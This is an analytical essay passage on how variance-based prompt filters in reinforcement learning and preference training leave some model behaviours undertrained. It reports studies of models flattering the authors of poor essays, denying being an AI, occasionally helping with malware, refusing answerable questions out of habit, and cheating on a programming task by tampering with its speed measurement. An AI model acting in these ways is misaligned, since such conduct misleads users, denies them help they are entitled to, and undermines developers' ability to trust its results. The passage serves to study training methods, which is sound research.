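Bae and colleagues' pass-rate window is one of the best-tested filters of this kind. They sample sixteen responses per prompt and keep prompts whose pass rate falls inside the window until the batch is full. The average score of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3 to 29.8 with a window of 20–80% and to 30.1 with one of 30–70%. Filters that cut only one end did slightly worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues train on the same responses they use for filtering, which makes the cutoffs more gradual but doesn't restore the weight on prompts with pass rates near 100%. Under the 20–80% window, Davis and Recht's formula gives prompts with a 95% pass rate about a thirtieth of the weight of prompts with a 50% pass rate.

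Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to favour prompts with intermediate pass rates. They state that the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which peaks at a pass rate $p$ of 50%. This holds only as an approximation for large $\beta$. At $p = \tfrac12$ the exact divergence is $\log\cosh(1/2\beta)$, which is always below the stated bound, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the divergence peaks at a pass rate of about 10%. The divergence is also zero when the model never succeeds. They call the starting policy "already optimal" in this case, but it is optimal only in the sense that none of its responses would earn a reward. For example, the divergence would be zero for a model that flatters the writer of every poor essay, even though the model has not learned candour.

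*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) uses a narrower range. It samples eight responses per prompt, trains only on prompts where at most half are correct, and permanently removes any prompt where more than 80% are. Its model still improved from 84.5% to 93.2% on MATH-500, a standard test, almost matching the 93.5% of a model trained with dynamic sampling. Training on hard problems evidently improved performance on easier ones, so a model can improve on problems outside the range it trains on. The narrow range seems to help some methods more than others. Compared with dropping only ties, it raised ReNCE's average score from 58.9 to 63.0 but made almost no difference to a model trained with the method from *DAPO*.

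*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pilot-Commit, which saves computation by testing each prompt with part of its response budget first. In a typical setting, it generates 16 pilot responses, skips the prompt for now if fewer than 12.5% or more than 75% are correct, and otherwise generates 48 more. If all the pilot responses are correct, it removes the prompt permanently. The method reached the same accuracy as GRPO with as little as half the responses. Kim and colleagues write that it preserves the training objective, which is true of the loss on each prompt they keep, but the 75% cut gives little or no weight to improving a prompt's accuracy beyond that level. In their tests, moving this cut anywhere from 62.5% to 100% made little difference to final accuracy.

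The calculation of $h$ also applies to values, because it needs only a judge that passes or fails responses. The reassuring test results carry over less well. A model's average score on mathematics problems can stay the same while its pass rate on a particular prompt falls from 99.9% to 98%, and few people would mind. For a request for help building a weapon, the same fall means twenty times as many failures. Hard and easy mathematics problems also share methods of solution, whereas practice at refusing ambiguous hacking requests may do little to make a model honest about being an AI.

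The judge is also different. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, so the reassuring result about tied groups often won't apply. Kim and colleagues list learned reward models as the most immediate open problem for their method. Still, there is interest in using these filters more widely. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on tasks without checkable answers, includes dynamic sampling in its technical background.

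### Out-of-date pass rates

A filter can act only on the pass rate it last measured. Suppose a model always refuses a malware request at the start of training, but later helpfulness updates lower its refusal rate to 70%. A filter that samples eight new responses will get a mix of refusals and compliance 94% of the time, and training on the prompt will resume, but a filter that relies on the old measurement will keep dropping the prompt. Gholipour and colleagues warn that computation goes to the wrong prompts when estimates are out of date, and that if a prompt is permanently removed, later regression can't be detected unless the developer revisits it. The training logs won't show the regression either if they average rewards only over the remaining prompts.

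A filter can also remove a prompt because of a lucky sample. With eight responses per prompt, ReNCE removes a prompt if at least seven are correct. A prompt with a true pass rate of 70% has a 26% chance of reaching that threshold each time the filter tests it. In Pilot-Commit, a prompt with a true pass rate of 90% has a 19% chance of getting sixteen correct pilot responses and being removed from training.

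The published algorithm for ReNCE counts a response as positive if it ties for the highest reward in its group. If all eight responses are wrong and earn the same reward, all eight count as positive, and the algorithm marks the prompt as mastered. As published, the rule would permanently remove the essay prompt that the model always answers with flattery. Zhang and Stratos describe mastered prompts as easy ones, so they probably didn't intend this, and their code may handle the case differently.

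Kim and colleagues defend permanently removing solved prompts by citing a run of ordinary GRPO, in which 81.2% of the prompts that the model fully solved in the second pass through the data were still fully solved in the third. The model didn't necessarily get worse on the other 18.8%, because with sixteen responses per prompt, a constant pass rate of 98.7% would produce the same figure by chance. But the run is weak evidence that removal is safe, because it kept every prompt in training. Whenever some responses to a solved prompt failed, the next update pushed against those failures. Permanent removal would leave such failures undetected and uncorrected.

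Relapses are most likely to go unnoticed when preference data is filtered only once, as is common. Methods that keep testing prompts are less likely to miss them. Bae and colleagues choose the least-visited prompts first, so each prompt gets tested again. One version of Reinforce-Ada keeps a running pass rate that gives older results less weight, and adds a small prior so that a run of failures never brings the estimate to zero. Even a frequently updated estimate can miss a rare failure. If a model complies with a malware request one time in a thousand, eight new responses will all be refusals 99.2% of the time.

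## Which behaviours get too little training

A variance filter depends only on how a judge scores a handful of responses, and different situations can produce the same low variance. The model may always behave well, or always badly. It may fail so rarely that a small sample contains no failure. Its responses may differ in ways that don't affect the judge's scores, or they may all take the same side of a question on which people disagree. On some prompts the model would learn just as little without the filter, so the filter is not always the cause when such behaviours go untrained.

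| Behaviour | Example | What the model learns without a filter | What a filter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always right | Says truthfully that it is an AI | Little, but the prompt limits drift | Removes that limit |
| Always wrong | Praises every poor essay | Nothing | Nothing at first, but a one-time filter also blocks later learning |
| Wrong very rarely | Helps with malware once in a thousand responses | A little, from the few failures | Nothing, or an almost total loss, depending on which responses it tests |
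| Varies in ways the judge ignores | Invents a source in some summaries | Nothing useful | Harm only if a better judge would have labelled the pair |
| Always takes the same side | Gives only secular advice about grief | Almost nothing about the other side | May remove the few exceptions |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far preference training moves a behaviour if it reaches the policy that best balances reward against straying from the starting model. Take the earlier simplification, in which a response is good with probability $p$ and good responses score $m$ points more than bad ones. Ideal training multiplies the odds of a good response by $w = e^{m/\beta}$, so the pass rate changes by

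$$p' - p = p(1-p)\,\frac{w-1}{1-p+pw}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in reward variance, so training barely changes a behaviour that hardly varies, with or without a filter. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost no effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) where the starting model is already confident. That holds for mild training. If $w$ is 2, refusals of the hacking request rise from 60% to 75%, while candid reviews of poor essays rise only from 2% to 4%. If $w$ is 20, refusals reach 97%, but candid reviews also rise to 29%. Strong training could therefore make a rare good behaviour much more common, as long as the samples contain enough of it, but a behaviour that starts at exactly zero stays there for any $w$.

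### Almost always right

With $w$ at 20, the share of truthful answers to "Are you an AI assistant?" rises from 99% to 99.95%. If a million people asked, the number of false answers would fall from 10,000 to about 500. The improvement comes entirely from the occasional sample in which the model denies being an AI.

The more important loss is probably the restraint on drift that settled prompts provide through neutral pairs and the penalty for leaving the reference model. An experiment on factual questions suggests how easily training can remove an answer that a model always gets right. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train two small models to answer short questions or say "I don't know". Answers the judge accepted earned 1, rejected answers 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B named the capital of the Roman Empire correctly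 in all 32 samples. After 120 steps with a strict judge, it replied "I don't know". It did the same for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had known, none of which appeared in training.

The cause was twelve of the 750 training questions, in which the model correctly named the capitals of former states. The judge rejected eleven of those answers because it was slightly uncertain about them. Yue and Vance then built a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The model refused to name 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

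A dozen prompts can evidently determine how a model behaves across a whole category, and a filter that discards most of a dataset could easily discard that many. But this experiment compares rewarding the right answers with penalizing them, whereas a filter would leave them out. A filter applied before training might even have prevented the damage, because if a model gives the same right answer every time and the judge rejects every copy, the scores are all equal and the filter would remove the prompt along with the judge's mistake.

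### Always wrong

Now suppose the trained model says "I don't know" in every sample. Each response earns 0.5, so the model gets no signal that an answer would have been better. As with the flattering essay reviews, the sampling causes the problem, and training without a filter could not correct it.

Stronger models also make uniform errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues asked nine Qwen and Llama models factual questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all repeated it. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. The entropy over meanings that Kuhn and colleagues proposed scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting inconsistent errors, where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. These models are now old, so the frequencies may have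 changed, but any measure of variation will have difficulty detecting an error that doesn't vary.

A better reinforcement learning method may not help if the prompts stay the same. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a network with ten arms of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a named end. The model never succeeded. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three methods that should cope better with scarce rewards, because they credit useful intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods, although the model could learn an easier version of the task with any of them when it began with about 20% success.

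Mixing in an equal number of networks with five arms of five nodes worked. The model learned those first and then solved the large ones. Adding easy two-armed networks did not help, because the model learned to check only two arms. By analogy, a developer who wants a model to be candid about mediocre essays might add essays with glaring faults, which the model already criticizes sometimes. But the model could then learn to criticize only glaring faults.

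A one-time filter does add harm here, because it would discard hard prompts that become valuable later in training. It would keep the five-armed networks and discard the ten-armed ones, since every early attempt at the ten-armed networks fails. Prakash and Buvanesh happened to train a model on the five-armed networks alone, and it solved about 65% of the ten-armed ones. A model trained on both solved about 85%.

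Ordinary monitoring may not reveal needless refusals. For every 100 new questions, the models that Yue and Vance trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, while models trained with equally strict but random rejections refused 26.6. The totals were nearly the same, but the judges had concentrated the refusals in a few kinds of question. Using a majority vote of five judges didn't help, since it still removed 85% of the known former-state capitals in one model and 95% in the other. It is unclear whether this happens outside short factual questions. When Yue and Vance tried a refusal task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

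### Wrong very rarely

Suppose a model helps with malware once in every thousand responses, and a developer samples eight responses to each of 10,000 malware prompts. About 80 of these groups of eight will contain a failure, and a filter that drops only tied groups will keep all of them.

If the developer instead trains on new responses to the 80 prompts that pass, each new group has a 0.8% chance of containing a failure, so the expected number of useful groups falls from 80 to less than one.

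That calculation assumes every prompt carries the same risk. The average failure rate would be identical if the model complied half the time with 20 of the prompts and never with the rest. A separate test would then find nearly all of the 20, and the filter would direct training to the prompts that need it. Real failures probably lie between these extremes, since some phrasings of a harmful request work better than others. A developer can't tell from the average rate alone which case applies.

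### Differences the judge ignores

A model might write two clear summaries of the same report, one of which cites a source that doesn't exist. If the judge looks only at clarity, it gives both the same score and the filter drops the prompt. Unfiltered training with the same judge would do no better, because the choice of winner wouldn't depend on the invented source. It might do worse if the false citation made the summary look more authoritative.

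The filter adds harm when one judge selects the prompts and a better one labels them. In the method of Guo and colleagues, an inexpensive reward model decides which prompts people will see. A person comparing two summaries might check them against the source, but never sees a pair that the filter has discarded. The method needs fewer labels, but it loses what the more careful judge could have contributed on the prompts the reward model rejects.

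Language-model judges miss many errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of such judges for software agents that carry out transactions, cites two earlier findings. Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude detected errors in model responses far less often than people did, and Jain and colleagues found in 2025 that judges rejected fewer than a quarter of bad outputs.

Even a capable judge may overlook an error it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct.

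The pattern holds for more recent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one statistical measure, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models also made nearly all the confident errors that a different type of judge, a commercial one, made.

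Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60%, because it covers every question the smaller model got wrong, including those the larger one got right, whereas the 60% covers only questions both models got wrong. The answers were also free text rather than a choice among four. Both results are compatible with a judge that catches many of a model's errors but consistently shares others.

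Using a judge unlike the model might shrink that remainder. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small judges made many more mistakes of their own, so a filter that relied on them would keep many prompts because of those mistakes.

### Always on the same side

A model can also give uniform responses to a prompt where no answer is wrong. Some people who write that they are struggling with a loss may hope for a reply that affirms their faith, while others may hope for a secular one. If the model only ever offers secular comfort, nobody can choose a reply that affirms faith.

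Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how common this is in the study behind *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of preferences. They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. For most prompts, the responses offered differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

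People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but almost all the English responses from the 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The range of these responses covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues write that in 60% to 80% of cases, none of four sampled responses was traditional or survival-oriented. Their averages over the 21 models imply slightly higher figures, of 85% for traditional values and 70% for survival values.

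The survey also offered an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B, which people chose from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. The main analysis leaves those choices out, so the 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of people dislike what models write. Many people were apparently content with the default, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values.

The researchers then tested whether training could teach a model the missing values. They took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o pick the one of four responses that best expressed a given value. The four responses came from one model at ordinary settings, from the 21 models that supplied PRISM's original responses, or from one model asked to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this last method *negatively correlated sampling*, because having one kind of response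 in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with at least one survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%.

The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4o rated the trained Llama-3.1-8B as expressing the value better than the original. A result of 50 means no change.

| Method | Traditional: one model | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: diverse request | Survival: one model | Survival: 21 models | Survival: diverse request |
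|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49.0 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 40.1 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5 | 56.3 | 69.6 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 51.2 | 58.3 | 82.7 | 49.2 | 65.0 | 79.6 |

All four methods failed with one model's ordinary responses. Responses from 21 models helped a little, and deliberately different responses from a single model helped much more, except when the researchers only put examples in the prompt. Part of the GRPO gain on survival values may come from the weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model that they used with the diverse data. The DPO settings were the same throughout these comparisons, so the DPO result is easier to interpret. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the outcome, which is a fair test of whether a model can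 learn a judge's preference but is weaker evidence of whether people would notice the difference.

None of this involved a variance filter, so the sampling alone explains the failure. A filter might have helped in this unusual set-up, because the judge scored exactly the value in question. When the judge gave the leading responses equal scores, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, and a filter would have removed many of those meaningless labels.

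In an ordinary pipeline, the judge scores general quality, and the few sets that happen to contain a traditional response may look no more varied than the rest. Asking the model for diverse responses doesn't fully solve this problem. If the judge reproduces people's average verdicts, the filter still discards any comparison on which people divide evenly, including those the developer created deliberately. *Community Alignment* avoids this by recording 233,319 individual choices from 3,603 people. The diverse responses are also not strictly on-policy, since the model would rarely have written some of them without being asked.

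### Why other models add so little

Sampling from 21 models brought so little improvement because responses are similar across models as well as within each model. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

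Much of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. Two responses to one prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. Simple counts also suggest some convergence. When 15 recent models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, and each of the many alternatives was much less common.

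Nobody has a good human baseline for these prompts. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also reworded the prompts to ask for originality, which reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% among responses with a clear idea. The number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably, so rewording may give a filter more variation to measure without giving the judge many more ideas to choose from.

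### A learned value or an untested habit?

Uniform responses may show that a model has learned the value. If it truthfully says that it is an AI in every sample, more training on the question could be a waste. On factual questions, agreement among samples is decent evidence that the answer is right. Yue and Vance called an answer confident if at least 20 of 32 samples agreed on it, and confident right answers were six times as common as confident wrong ones. But the strength of this evidence varied widely. For one model on one set of trivia questions, answers on which 29 of 32 samples agreed were right only half the time.

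Values usually have no answer key, and repeating one prompt can't show whether a model has learned a value, because everything that might change the behaviour stays the same. A better test is to vary the prompt and check that the behaviour changes when the reason for it changes, but not when irrelevant details do. Praise should depend on the quality of the essay, so a developer can submit good and bad essays and see whether the reviews differ. Refusal should depend on harm, so the model should still refuse a malware request placed inside a story, but answer a user who asks how a firewall works.

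By that standard, the refusals about former states were a habit, because the model said "I don't know" even to questions it could answer. Yue and Vance showed this by preventing the trained model from producing those words. It then gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Blocking a stock reply is an easy way to see what the model would otherwise say, and a developer could try something similar with stock praise. But this test isn't enough to show that a behaviour is a habit. A model that refuses malware requests for good reasons might also comply if every form of refusal were blocked, which would show only that it can still write malware.

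The political lean that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found is harder to classify. The models could write traditional responses when asked for variety, so the lean is a default rather than a limit on what they can do. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values on the same everyday prompts. This could be a reasonable adaptation to a different audience or an accident of the Hindi text they learned from. Asking in Hindi on behalf of a user who describes themselves as secular would help distinguish the two, since the shift should weaken for that user only if the models are adapting to their audience.

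A developer could ask the identity question in several languages, in the middle of a long role-play, and as a user who insists that they are talking to a person. If the model still tells the truth to anyone who sincerely wants to know, that is some evidence that the plain question needs no more training, and much stronger evidence than a thousand samples of the plain question would be.

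## Whether neglected behaviours persist or decay

A variance filter can leave a behaviour with no preference data, but the model may still learn the behaviour well. For example, a filter drops the question "Are you an AI assistant?" when the model already answers it truthfully. The truthful answer may persist from earlier training. It may become more reliable if practice at refusing hacking requests makes the model more careful in general. It may also erode, because updates from other prompts change the parameters that produce it.

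For a small training step, the outcome depends on how two gradients line up. If training takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the contested prompts, the rate $v$ of the neglected behaviour changes by about

$$\Delta v \approx -\eta\,\nabla v \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}.$$

The dot product of the two gradients is near zero if they involve mostly different parameters. Otherwise, its sign determines whether the neglected behaviour improves or erodes. Variance filters do not measure this product.

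Settled good behaviours have some protection against drift. If drift lowers the log-odds of every good behaviour by 1, refusals of the hacking request fall from 60% to 36%, but truthful answers to the identity question fall only from 99% to 97.3%. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the fall from 99% to 97.3% nearly triples the rate of false answers.

### Stances before and after preference training

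In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's stances change during fine-tuning and then preference training. They selected 550 questions from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

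Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. Of the examples closest in subject to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, mostly because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a side, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Fine-tuning shifted the models in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so these political leanings were side effects.

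Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which fits most of their results, but in one comparison support for climate action rose by as much as 27 points. They found that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. A variance filter wouldn't correct this, because it keeps pairs with a clear score gap, whatever caused it. The filter probably wouldn't do much harm either. If the full dataset barely moves stances, training on part of it should not move them far, unless the full set contains large opposite effects that cancel out.

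To test whether preference training *can* move stances, the researchers had another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They rewarded one side or the other with three methods, namely DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy), and proximal policy optimization (PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates its own responses and a reward model scores them). The table shows how far the rewarded stance on abortion rose, in percentage points.

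| Fine-tuning data | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Support | +11 | +41 | +14 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +35 | +68 | +7 |

The WildChat rows are for the smaller Llama model. The Alpaca rows are less certain because the paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen, and one set is almost certainly a copying error.

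Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. I expect sampling to matter as well.

The published changes imply that the model fine-tuned on WildChat was neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time and opposed it at most 10% of the time, so PPO had few opposing responses to reward. The model fine-tuned on Alpaca opposed abortion at least 17% of the time, and PPO moved it by 35 points. DPO didn't depend on the model's own samples, because another model had written both responses in every pair.

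Different settings explain part of the contrast. DPO's learning rate was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so its steps were much larger. But SimPO, which used the same pairs as DPO, still raised support by 43 points from the WildChat starting point, where PPO did not raise it at all. A settled stance can therefore be very hard to change with the model's own responses even when responses from elsewhere change it easily.

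### The Gemini comparison

Google DeepMind's informal update *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda, 2026) reports similar persistence in much larger models. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. They compared the results with the production models, which also went through reinforcement learning and other stages.

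The researchers tested the fine-tuned and production models for wrong choices in ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe responses to harmful requests, and cheating on a programming task by interfering with the speed measurement. They also ran both sets of models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and counted unwanted behaviours. The two sets scored similarly throughout.

This is good evidence that a great deal of later training can leave safety behaviour roughly where fine-tuning put it, but weaker evidence about what later training could do if developers aimed it at safety. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's safety training during reinforcement learning may just have been ineffective, and another pointed out that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. The researchers don't extend the claim to other model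 families. Similar totals can also hide changes within a category, as they did when Yue and Vance's models stopped naming the capitals of former states.

### Forgetting after training on another task

A more demanding test is to train a model on one task and check whether it gets worse at others, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks, including one for truthfulness. Scores on those benchmarks stayed nearly constant as GRPO improved the model at its new task, but fell substantially when supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements.

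Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), and they also measured loss of safety. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the training task and the average loss on five other tasks, two of which test safety. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
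| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both groups trace the difference to on-policy sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two that used responses from other sources. The on-policy methods caused little forgetting, even when the model only imitated its own correct answers. The other two, including the preference method SimPO, caused much more.

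Their explanation is that a model learning from its own successes moves towards the nearest policy that always succeeds. Suppose one samples from a starting policy $\pi_0$ and throws away every response that fails. Of all the distributions that contain only passing responses, the resulting distribution $q$ has the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_0$, and that divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p},$$

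where $p$ is the pass rate. For the hacking prompt, with $p$ at 60%, it is 0.51. For candid reviews of poor essays, with $p$ at 2%, it is 3.9. Contested prompts therefore demand less movement than prompts on which the model nearly always fails. If movement causes forgetting, a filter that keeps the first kind and drops the second should make forgetting milder, which is a point in its favour.

Studies disagree about how closely forgetting tracks the distance a model moves during training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training runs moved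 the model almost exactly the same distance by another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

The advantage of on-policy data is also less general than the first results suggested. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) examines distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Training on the student's own responses had no consistent benefit, and at equal learning rates it usually caused slightly more forgetting than off-policy training. The learning rate mattered most. In distillation, the teacher provides the target whichever model generated the responses, so on-policy sampling may do less to keep the student near its starting point.

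For preference training, it matters when the developer draws the samples. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, sampled once before training. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points with GRPO. Drawing new responses at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting in the Qwen models they tried. Developers who use DPO commonly sample responses once, so their data soon stop being strictly on-policy. But DPO also uses rejected responses and a reference policy, and neither group tested it on a model's own samples.

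A filter removes the penalty for drifting on settled prompts. Judging by these experiments, that is probably a smaller problem than the theory alone suggests, at least in short runs of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with and without one, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

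Where reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, penalising policy movement on the remaining prompts may not help. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an earlier task is limited by how far the policy has moved on that task's own texts. Standard training measures movement only on the current prompts, which protects old behaviour only if the old and new prompts are similar. For example, a penalty measured on hacking requests would do little to preserve the model's answers about its identity.

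### Refusals and honesty

Average scores on other tasks are weak evidence about any particular value, so it helps to look at refusals and honesty separately. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,418 unsafe or sensitive prompts to models before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points across six models trained by reinforcement learning, but rose by 25 points across two models that other groups had fine-tuned on mathematics.

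The average for reinforcement learning is more reassuring than the individual results. Two of the six models started from a mathematics model that responded harmfully to more than half of the prompts, and their large improvements account for the whole decline. In the pooled published results for the other four, harmful responses rose by about 2 points. In the largest model, they rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the biggest set of prompts, well outside the margin of error. The two fine-tuned models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter model reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so reinforcement learning still increased harmful responses much less than fine-tuning did.

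Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when safety survives. At the ideal solution, the share of safe responses to a prompt changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta},$$

where $s$ is the chance that a given kind of response is safe, $g$ is the chance that it earns the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying. The change is zero if success has nothing to do with safety. It is also zero if the model always responds safely to begin with, because $s$ then doesn't vary. But the derivation treats each prompt as if the policy could change its responses there without affecting any others. It leaves out shared parameters, which are the main reason to expect erosion.

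Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken safety gradually. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuning on school mathematics moved models further from their starting point, although larger models lost less. A falling refusal rate can overstate the loss of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models comply with unsafe requests more often than they produce harmful text, because some responses are safe without being refusals.

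Honesty about uncertainty has eroded more easily. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics questions before training and 8% after. The other models showed similar declines.

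Neglect was only part of the cause. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so guessing never scored worse than admitting ignorance. The training problems all had answers, and none showed the model when admitting ignorance would be right. A variance filter could plausibly strengthen this incentive to guess, because it keeps problems the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, where a guess has a real chance of being correct.

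The same study has the clearest example of improvement by generalization. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The Qwen model then gave that reply to 85% of the unanswerable mathematics questions. It also said "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% after ordinary training, although it was trained only on mathematics problems. But the study didn't test answerable factual questions, so the model may have begun to say "I don't know" to those too. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. A small specialist mathematics model hardly learned the behaviour from the 10% mixture and needed 30%.

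A neglected behaviour therefore seems most likely to erode when training rewards an incompatible behaviour on similar prompts. Mathematics training taught the models to guess at unanswerable mathematics questions, and they began to guess at unanswerable factual questions too. By the same logic, training a model to refuse hacking requests is more likely to erode its helpful answers about firewalls than its truthful answers about being an AI, because hacking and firewall requests use similar words but call for opposite responses.

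### Good habits and bad ones

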